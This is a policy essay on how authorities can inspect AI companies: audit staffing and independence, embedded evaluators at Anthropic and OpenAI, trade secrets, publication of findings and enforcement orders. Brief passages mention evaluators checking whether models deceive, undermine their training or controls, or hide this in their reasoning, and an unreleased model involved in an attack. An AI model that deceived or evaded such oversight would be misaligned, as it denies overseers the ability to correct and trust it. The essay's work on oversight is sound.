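EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) examined how well prepared governments were for AI more than it examined their algorithms. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European association of national audit offices, used a shared set of more than 92 questions. Every country reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Governments did not consistently monitor their AI projects, and the measures they used were often about efficiency. A benefits agency that measures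 only how quickly caseworkers clear applications may not know how many people it wrongly delayed, so inspectors would have to work that out from the logs.

Every country also reported a shortage of AI experts. The audit relied largely on governments' own answers, and some offices could not get answers to every question, but a government has little reason to invent a shortage. Audit authorities will compete for the same people as the agencies they inspect.

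### Four ways to staff an inspection

An authority can employ inspectors, appoint outside experts, rely on private auditors, or assign a permanent team to one company. The costs in the table use the €120,000 assumption, except those for private auditors.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's own staff | Full legal powers | The company neither picks nor pays them, but they may have worked for it or hope to | About €200,000 in staff costs per audit |
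| Appointed experts | Whatever the authority can demand and chooses to share | The authority checks their ties before appointing them | Fees only when the authority needs them, probably at market rates |
| Private auditors | Whatever the law or a contract requires the company to give | Weakest when the company chooses and pays them | From about $300,000 to several million dollars a year, usually paid by the company |
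| Permanent supervisors | The broadest, because they can keep asking | Years of contact may make them sympathetic to the company | €1.8 million to €2.4 million a year for a team of 15 to 20 |

The authority's own staff should run any audit that might end in a fine or an order, because somebody has to answer for the decision. But a national authority might need an expert on medical images only twice a year, and employing one permanently would waste money.

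### Experts appointed under EU rules

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, and its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how to choose them. Article 75a(7) of the AI Act also provides for outside experts in the AI Office's supervision of systems.

Under Article 4, the Commission normally publishes a call for applicants and may keep a standing list from which it can appoint experts without another competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Article 3 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, not only the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

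If the Commission disqualified everyone with such a contract, it would lose many of the people who know these models best. METR, for example, is funded by donations, but several AI companies have given it access and free tokens. It also gives technical help to the AI Office. The regulation requires the Commission to "take into account" these ties, which leaves it room to judge. A sensible policy would exclude anyone who has a recent contract with the company under evaluation, and allow other contracts if the expert discloses them.

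A provider can send the Commission a reasoned objection to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This high standard makes sense because a company could otherwise use objections to delay an evaluation or remove an expert it feared. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or who stops protecting confidential information.

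Smaller countries can also use outside experts. Article 69 of the Act lets member states call on the scientific panel, although they may have to pay for its help. An authority that uses outside experts still needs someone on its own staff who can judge their work.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Private firms could supply many more inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimated what each of their four levels of assurance would require, and called the costs highly uncertain.

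| Assurance level | Duration | Who carries it out | Main safeguard for independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Accredited organisations, sometimes with subcontractors | Cooling-off periods, and income from several sources | $1 million or more |
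| 3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Someone other than the audited company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several separately chosen teams check the company | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

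The 12-week state audit budgeted above would fall between levels 1 and 2 in effort. Its inspectors could use legal powers to look in more places than a private auditor at those levels, but a team of six would not have time to look everywhere.

In the table, the audited company may pay the auditor at the two lower levels. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this is risky. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely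 report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety argument. Still, an AI authority could copy all three changes at modest cost by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund, and having its own staff repeat a random selection of each auditor's tests. The same changes could apply to the licensed verifiers proposed in the United States.

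### Supervision that never stops

All the audits described so far come to an end, but regulators supervise banks and nuclear plants continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These staff read daily, weekly and monthly reports, met managers regularly, and looked more deeply into anything that worried them.

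There is a good case for supervising frontier developers in this way. Annual audits miss changes made between audits, and audits timed to a product launch miss models that the company uses only internally, which may carry some of the greatest risks. A permanent team would also learn how the company works and whom to ask. If there are five such developers, a team of 15 to 20 at each would require 75 to 100 people in total, up to twice the staff of the 30-audit programme. No government could afford this for every software firm that sells to a benefits agency, and few of those firms would justify it.

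The resident inspector's office is the most visible part of this arrangement, but a continuing right to information matters more. This right lets inspectors see internal reports as staff write them, question employees, and ask for records that a standard form omits. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. An AI supervisor could also work remotely most of the time, because an AI company's important evidence is mostly digital, whereas a nuclear inspector may need to look at a valve. The supervisor could visit to examine weights on the company's equipment or to talk to engineers about things they never wrote down.

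Placing inspectors in a company's offices is much less useful if they have no right to search its systems. METR's reviewers worked in OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 but did not have this access.

Supervisors with extensive access may still fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had been on site throughout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had earlier let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that the commission did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

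### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 two AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises for longer periods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every frontier developer allow this, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

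On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six team members had company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic could require some redactions but could not veto METR's reports.

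METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks on a single question. The budget above allows 72 person-weeks for a whole audit. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. It received free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

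METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, but it redacted nothing. Their only source was the internal risk report, while the later team had seen confidential data on how Anthropic trains its models. Evaluators with deeper access will usually see more that the company wants to keep secret, so their reports can be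 harder for outsiders to check.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

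Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. It can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and study selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

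Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the board committee would know but the public would not.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team is checking whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a firm answer. Apollo can say so publicly, which is useful, but it cannot make OpenAI reverse the decision.

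*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot withdraw. The point about authority is clearly right. The charge of closeness is harder to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, but it has also publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside even if the work was honest, because outsiders cannot check how such ties affect an auditor's judgement.

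### Hiring from industry without being captured by it

An authority needs some people who have worked at AI companies. Someone who has trained large models knows which records a training run normally produces and will notice when one is missing. But they may also have friends at a company they inspect, own its shares, or hope to return to it. Regulators use the term "capture" for the general danger that officials come to favour a company's interests over the public's, whether for money or because they spend their days with its staff.

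The authority can require new inspectors to sell their shares and bar them from inspecting a former employer for a year or more. With five leading developers, a recruit from one could still inspect the other four. It is harder to control where inspectors work after they leave. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they recently supervised, but a long ban would put off engineers who already give up a large part of their pay to join the authority. The authority could pay inspectors for part of the period in which they may not work for companies they inspected.

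Moving inspectors between companies also helps keep them independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant. AI changes quickly, so a limit of three years might give inspectors enough time to learn a company's systems without growing too attached to its staff.

Inspectors can also ask several companies the same question at once, which makes it harder for one company to persuade them that its weaknesses are normal. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each volunteered to give access to their most capable internal models. An authority could do the same without waiting for every company to volunteer.

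### Who should pay

Taxpayers can fund inspections, or the authority can charge companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry. EU product law allows member states to let their authorities reclaim the costs of dealing with a product that broke the rules. Article 75a(1) of the AI Act provides for charging costs to companies that the AI Office supervises.

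Charging companies for inspections seems fair, since they create the need for them. But a €200,000 bill that a frontier developer would barely notice could ruin the software firm in the benefits case. If only companies that break the rules pay, the authority gains money from finding a breach, and the company can claim that this influenced the inspectors. An annual levy based on revenue avoids both problems, because small firms pay little and the authority's income does not depend on what it finds.

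The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a levy of this kind on the largest online platforms, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged it, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. An AI levy would be safer with its formula written into the law from the start.

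A levy still leaves some conflicts of interest. If a handful of developers pay most of it, they may lobby for a smaller authority, and the government may agree. Setting the budget for several years at a time would make it harder for a company to get the authority's funding cut during an investigation.

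## Publishing findings while protecting trade secrets

By the end of an inspection, the authority has learned facts about the company that competitors would pay for and facts about the product that users need to know. Some facts are both. In the benefits case, for example, a claimant's payment may have been late because of a setting that the software firm spent months tuning.

An inspection reveals a company's secrets only to officials who must keep them confidential, though companies sometimes oppose inspections for fear of exposing those secrets. The authority decides separately, under different rules, whether it may then show the information to another company or to the public.

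### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know and cannot easily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law has a similar test, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it.

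A data-mixing recipe may well qualify as a trade secret. Suppose a developer runs hundreds of small experiments and learns that its models do best with 15% computer code and 8% mathematics in the training data. A competitor who learned those proportions could skip the experiments. The table gives other examples for each class of record.

| Record | Probably a trade secret | Contestable | Probably not |
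|---|---|---|---|
| Training manifest | Proportions of the data mix, filter settings found by experiment | Names of the datasets | A public dataset that the company has already said it used |
| Evaluation harness | Unpublished test tasks and scoring software | A failure rate that harms the public | A score the company advertises |
| Operational logs | Rules for routing requests between models | How many people a fault affected | The time of an outage that users noticed |

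The provider whose chatbot complied with 4% of harmful requests could argue that the figure is secret and that rivals would use it in their advertising. A recital in the EU directive helps this argument because it treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests.

The 4% figure does not help a rival build a better chatbot. The provider benefits from hiding it only because customers would object to it. It is also not hard to obtain, since anyone with an account and enough patience could measure it. The provider has a better case if the rate comes from internal logs that nobody outside could reproduce. Even then, the directive has an exception for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest.

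Personal details in the logs, such as a claimant's debts, are not the software firm's trade secrets, and the firm's consent would not entitle the authority to publish them.

### What the authority owes a company that hands over secrets

A company usually cannot refuse a lawful demand for information just because the answer contains trade secrets. In return, Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, secure it against intruders, and delete it once it has served the purpose for which they obtained it.

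The duty to delete could leave an authority without evidence if the company appeals two years later. The authority can reasonably argue that it needs the data until the appeal period ends. It can then delete its copy and keep the hash, which would let it show later which files it had examined.

The U.S. Trade Secrets Act (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1905*) bars federal officers and employees from leaking information they learn through their work, including from an examination or investigation. It protects trade secrets and a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and finances. An official who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job.

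The Act lists federal officials and a few other groups, such as employees of private organisations on assignment to an agency. It does not mention private inspectors like those the FRONTIER Act would license, so a law that relies on them needs its own secrecy rule. The ban covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can pass a statute letting an authority publish its findings.

### Showing the evidence to the accused company

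A company facing a fine must be able to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may be another company's trade secret. Suppose the European Commission concludes that a provider's safety tests were inadequate, partly because three competitors tested for the same danger more thoroughly. The provider cannot contest the comparison without details of the competitors' tests, which the competitors do not want to share.

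The European Commission dealt with this problem in Articles 8 and 9 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Companies that supplied documents have to justify their claims to secrecy:

1. The Commission can require a company to mark the documents or passages it considers confidential, and to say from whom it wants them kept.
2. It can set a deadline for the company to give reasons for each document or part of one, supply a readable version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each piece of information it removed.
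3. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
4. If the Commission decides that it can disclose something the company wants kept secret, it tells the company, which has one week to object.
5. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least a week after it notifies the company.

Stamping "confidential" on every page would not meet these requirements. A claim has a better chance if the company explains that paragraph 4 gives a filter setting, that it found the setting through 300 training runs, and that only twelve employees can see it. The Commission "may" treat an unsupported claim as void but does not have to, so a company that misses the deadline does not automatically lose protection. Even when a claim is well supported, the Commission may disclose the secret if there is an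 overriding interest in doing so. The company can use the final week to ask the EU's courts to stop the disclosure.

The accused company gets access to the file only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings. It then receives every document those findings mention, with secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file, normally without redactions, though the Commission may require them to read it at its premises. They must not be employees of the accused company or tell it what the documents contain. If they join the accused company or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end, they must inform the Commission.

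In the example, an outside expert could study the competitors' tests and write a defence explaining why the comparison is unfair. The provider would have to trust that defence without seeing all the evidence behind it. If the expert thinks the provider itself needs to see a document, the expert has one week to ask for a redacted version, which the Commission grants only in exceptional cases. The Commission can also withhold a document from the outside experts if disclosing it would harm its owner more than it would help the defence.

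The Article 8 rules on access to documents are a fair compromise, although they favour companies that can afford outside experts. They may also discourage some witnesses, because anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for proceedings against a company agrees that the company may get access to them. An outside evaluator with a confidentiality agreement may not be free to accept that.

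Articles 8 and 9 apply only when the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine for the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 75d(2) of the AI Act contains a shorter rule for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The accused company sees the file under negotiated terms, and the Office sets the terms if the parties cannot agree. The Commission may add detailed rules later. In the benefits case, where a national authority is in charge, access to the file depends mostly on national law.

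### Explaining a decision to the person it affected

The hotel cleaner whose housing support came eleven weeks late is not a party to the audit, but she may have her own right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out how this right works alongside trade secret protection.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not use it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

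The company argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company in this position must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that a country cannot have a general rule that always puts trade secrets ahead of the person's access to the information.

The agency could give the cleaner a useful explanation while revealing very little about the software. It could tell her that the register lookup failed and that her score would otherwise have been half as high, too low to trigger a flag. She does not need the code or the model's weights to contest that decision.

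The right in this case applies to automated decisions, and the agency might object that a caseworker made the decision about her. That objection would be weak if the caseworker spent 40 seconds on the case and simply accepted the flag. In an earlier ruling, from 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

### What an EU authority must publish

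Article 75d(4) requires the AI Office to publish certain decisions about the systems it supervises, with the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties. The public may not hear about an audit that ends without such a decision. When the Office publishes a decision, it must take account of confidential information.

| What the AI Office does | Must it publish? |
|---|---|
| Requests information, inspects premises or orders a company to keep data | No |
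| Opens a formal investigation | No |
| Makes a company's promises binding, or rejects them | Yes |
| Finds a breach or imposes a fine | Yes |
| Closes a formal investigation because it found no grounds for action | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Ends an inquiry before any formal investigation | No |

The last row leaves a large gap, because the Office can use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. If the company quietly fixes the fault at that stage, the Office may have no decision to publish, and the people the fault harmed may never find out about it. Other companies with the same fault would not learn from it either.

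The Office could still publish something. Article 17 of Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on product inspections, requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrets. It applies to national authorities and, with the necessary changes, to the AI Office. But the authority decides what is relevant, and an authority with too few lawyers may prefer to publish nothing. A better rule would require a short public notice for every completed audit, even if it named only the system, the questions and the outcome.

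Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions about general-purpose models. It lets the Commission ask companies to mark the secrets in a decision, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish some decisions. The public can also request Commission documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in release.

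### Freedom of information in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information it obtained from a person or company. This exemption has been much easier to use since 2019.

A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. To withhold such figures as confidential, most courts then required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. After a trial, a judge ordered the release because the harm to shops would not be substantial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private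 and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

If an AI developer gives a federal agency its internal failure rates under a promise of secrecy, the rates would probably meet this test, whether or not they are trade secrets. Under the older test, embarrassment or annoyed customers generally did not count as competitive harm, so the public had a better chance of seeing such rates.

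A 2016 amendment helps requesters somewhat by requiring an agency to reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a record. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) ruled that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. Justia's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) summarises the case, in which a science writer sought records on the accelerated approval of a drug for a neuromuscular disease. The agencies released more than 45,000 pages, some of them redacted, and the court upheld the redactions. The requirement would rarely make an agency release a high failure rate, because disclosure could lose the company customers, which is a commercial harm.

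Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. However, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to release most of the same information unless another law authorises it. The exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so an authority that wants to publish a failure rate should measure it itself. A rate that inspectors measured through ordinary customer accounts is much harder to describe as information the company supplied in confidence.

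### When the government has to pay

Publishing a trade secret can destroy its value, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

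The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978 the law specified what the agency could disclose, and Monsanto chose to submit data on those terms in return for the right to sell. Even if a disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation, not stop the disclosure.

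An AI law should specify from the start which findings the authority will publish. If it promises complete secrecy and a later government changes its mind, taxpayers may have to compensate the companies. But a state cannot demand every secret as a condition of doing business. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The lead opinion held that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not enough in return for giving up those secrets. A cigarette brand's ingredient list is more like an AI system's full training recipe than like its failure rate.

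### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how the developer cleaned them. xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

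On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in theory, but xAI had not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. According to PPC Land, the company never alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, had argued that xAI would probably have to show why compliance would harm it more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already posted summaries. But Sokhansanj thought xAI's claim could be stronger because the law covers models released before it existed, when developers could not have planned for the disclosure.

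The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted. He found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win even under that test. It was still unclear whether the law required more than necessary.

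xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

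Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo other laws that make AI companies publish information. The court could also allow some disclosure requirements and block others, as it did in a case about climate disclosures. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

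The free-speech argument is weaker against state audits, because an authority that publishes its own findings does not force the company to say anything. The company could still bring a trade-secret claim, but it would have to be more specific than xAI was.

### One finding at three levels

An authority can often avoid these disputes by writing the same finding for different readers. In the benefits case, the public version might read:

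> From 1 March to 30 April, the agency's AI assistant flagged 38% of seasonal workers' applications for a fraud check, compared with 12% of other applications. The assistant had lost access to a register of seasonal employers and treated employers it could not look up as nonexistent. The agency had also lowered the score needed for a flag, and a new version of the underlying model gave higher scores. Anyone whose payment was late can ask the agency for a review.

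Other regulators need enough detail to do their own work. An equality body may want to know which groups the flags affected most, and the data protection authority may want to know who changed what. Their version adds:

> The agency lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 on 24 February. The assistant's account lost access to the register on 26 February, and the model changed on 1 March. Inspectors ran one case 20 times on each version of the model, and its average score rose from 0.57 to 0.62. The average fell to 0.31 when they restored access to the register. Women made up 71% of the seasonal workers flagged and 52% of all applicants.

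The confidential annex is for the authority, the courts and the company whose secrets it contains:

> The software gives the model the same message for "access denied" and "no record found" (code extract 3). In training, the firm counted decisions twice if they came from the three years of stricter checks (manifest entry 14). Changing an applicant's continuous employment from five months to seven lowers the score by 0.09. Appendix B contains the 40 test applications.

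The annex includes the code and the training recipe because rivals could copy them. It includes the effect of two more months' employment because a dishonest applicant could exploit it, and the test applications because the firm could train its next version to pass them. The old threshold could probably go in the public version, since the agency has abandoned it and applicants never see their scores. If the annex also contains the AI company's secrets, the authority should split it so the software firm does not receive them.

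Publishing a hash of the annex would let a court check later that nobody had rewritten it after the public version appeared.

### What the public loses when an authority redacts

The public version above makes a serious omission by not mentioning that the firm gave double weight to decisions from years when caseworkers treated irregular income as a sign of fraud. Seasonal workers might consider this the most important fact in the report, but the firm could plausibly argue that it is part of a trade secret.

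Critics of redaction can point to a worse case, the Boeing 737 Max. After two of the aircraft crashed, Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration documents to show that the model was safe to fly again. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* cites them as an example of company records that could educate the public about serious safety risks. A passengers' group sued for the documents, but in 2023 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them under Exemption 4. Redaction can protect a regulator from criticism as well as a company from competition. In this case, outside engineers could not check the technical basis for the agency's decision to let the aircraft fly again, although the agency had also approved the original design.

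There are also good reasons to withhold details. If inspectors found 40 requests that made a chatbot give dangerous instructions, publishing the requests would let anyone use them. xAI argues in its appeal that even a partial account of its data sources could show competitors what to collect. But a summary that omits such details may be of little use. Popular AI notes that California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may be unable to find out whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

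The two objections mostly concern different information. People need to know what went wrong, how often, whom it affected and why, while attackers and rivals want to know how to reproduce something. An authority can usually publish the direction of an effect and withhold its size. In the benefits case, it could say that training gave extra weight to decisions from the stricter years without saying how much. Seasonal workers would then know what to challenge, and the firm's competitors would gain very little.

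If a conclusion depends on a trade secret, the authority should say so, as METR did about Anthropic's redactions, and have someone independent read the full version. This reader, who could be a judge or an expert from another country's authority, should confirm publicly whether the public version is fair. The public version should also mark each gap and describe what is missing, much as Article 9 requires of companies.

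Many secrets also become less sensitive over time. A prompt that defeats a filter stops being dangerous once the provider fixes the filter in every version still in use, and a training recipe matters less once competitors have better ones. Redactions of personal details should not expire, but an authority could set an expiry date for each of the others, perhaps 90 days after the repair for a security flaw and two years for a training method. It would then publish the passage unless the company shows that it still needs protection.

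## Orders, fines and other enforcement powers

Publishing a finding warns people about a faulty system but does not repair it, so an authority also needs the power to give orders and to punish companies that ignore them. It should use the mildest order that will work, because switching off a system also takes it away from customers who did nothing wrong.

| Finding | Measure that usually fits | What the authority must prove | Cost to innocent users |
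|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | A deadline to produce them, then a fine | The law required the record and the company cannot produce it | None at first |
| False records | A fine, an order to keep all data, an inspection | The record is wrong; for model providers, also intent or negligence | None |
| A correctable fault | A correction order or binding commitments, perhaps with an outside monitor | The fault breaks a rule, and what causes it | Small |
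| Continuing harm | Restriction of the harmful function, then suspension | People are still being harmed, and milder measures have failed or would fail | Moderate to high |
| A model built on unlawful data | Deletion | The company obtained or used the data unlawfully and trained this model on it | High if other products depend on the model |
| Imminent serious danger | An interim order, then withdrawal or recall | Urgency, and good early evidence | High |

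### Missing and false records

If a high-risk system has no technical documentation, the national authority first gives the provider time to supply it. If the provider does not, Article 83 of the AI Act requires the authority to restrict or prohibit the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn. This is a severe response to missing paperwork, but a provider can usually write the documents in a few weeks, so few cases should reach that point.

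Deleted logs are a harder problem because nobody can recreate them. The authority can fine whoever had to keep them and order better logging, but that does not help the people affected by the decisions the logs recorded. In the benefits case, a fair settlement would also have caseworkers review those people's applications again, at the expense of whoever lost the logs.

To prove that a record is false, the authority needs independent evidence, such as an earlier hash of the record or another organisation's log. If the authority finds one false entry, it has good reason to inspect the other records and order the company to keep all its data.

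### Correcting a fault

The authority should know the cause of a fault before it orders a correction. In the benefits case, restoring access to the register of seasonal employers would stop the current delays. But the software would still treat "access denied" as "no record found", so the next lost permission would cause the same problem. The order should therefore require both restoring access and correcting how the software handles denied access.

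The authority also has to check that the correction works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them a software update that made Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. Four months later the road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed.

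The European Parliament and the Council set out the procedure for systems under the AI Office in Article 75c. The Office sends the company its preliminary findings and explains what measures it is considering. If it then finds a breach, it orders the necessary measures and sets a reasonable deadline. The company must describe what it has done.

Once the Office has opened a formal investigation, a company can avoid a finding of breach by offering commitments under Article 75b. If the Office makes the commitments binding, it declares that there are no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments are quicker than a contested case, but the Office may settle for less than it could have ordered, and the public gets no ruling on whether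 the company broke the law.

An outside monitor can check whether a company keeps its promises, provided the company does not choose the monitor. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required Facebook to have outside assessors examine its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. An assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 found the controls effective, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors itself, so the company does not choose them.

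### Restriction, suspension, withdrawal and recall

If a system is still harming people, the authority can restrict it before considering suspension. The benefits agency could stop using the fraud flags but keep the summaries. The agency would miss some fraud, but suspending the whole assistant would delay everyone. If each of the 41,200 requests in March saved a caseworker ten minutes, suspending the assistant would add almost 6,900 hours of work a month, which would take about 46 more people working 150 hours each.

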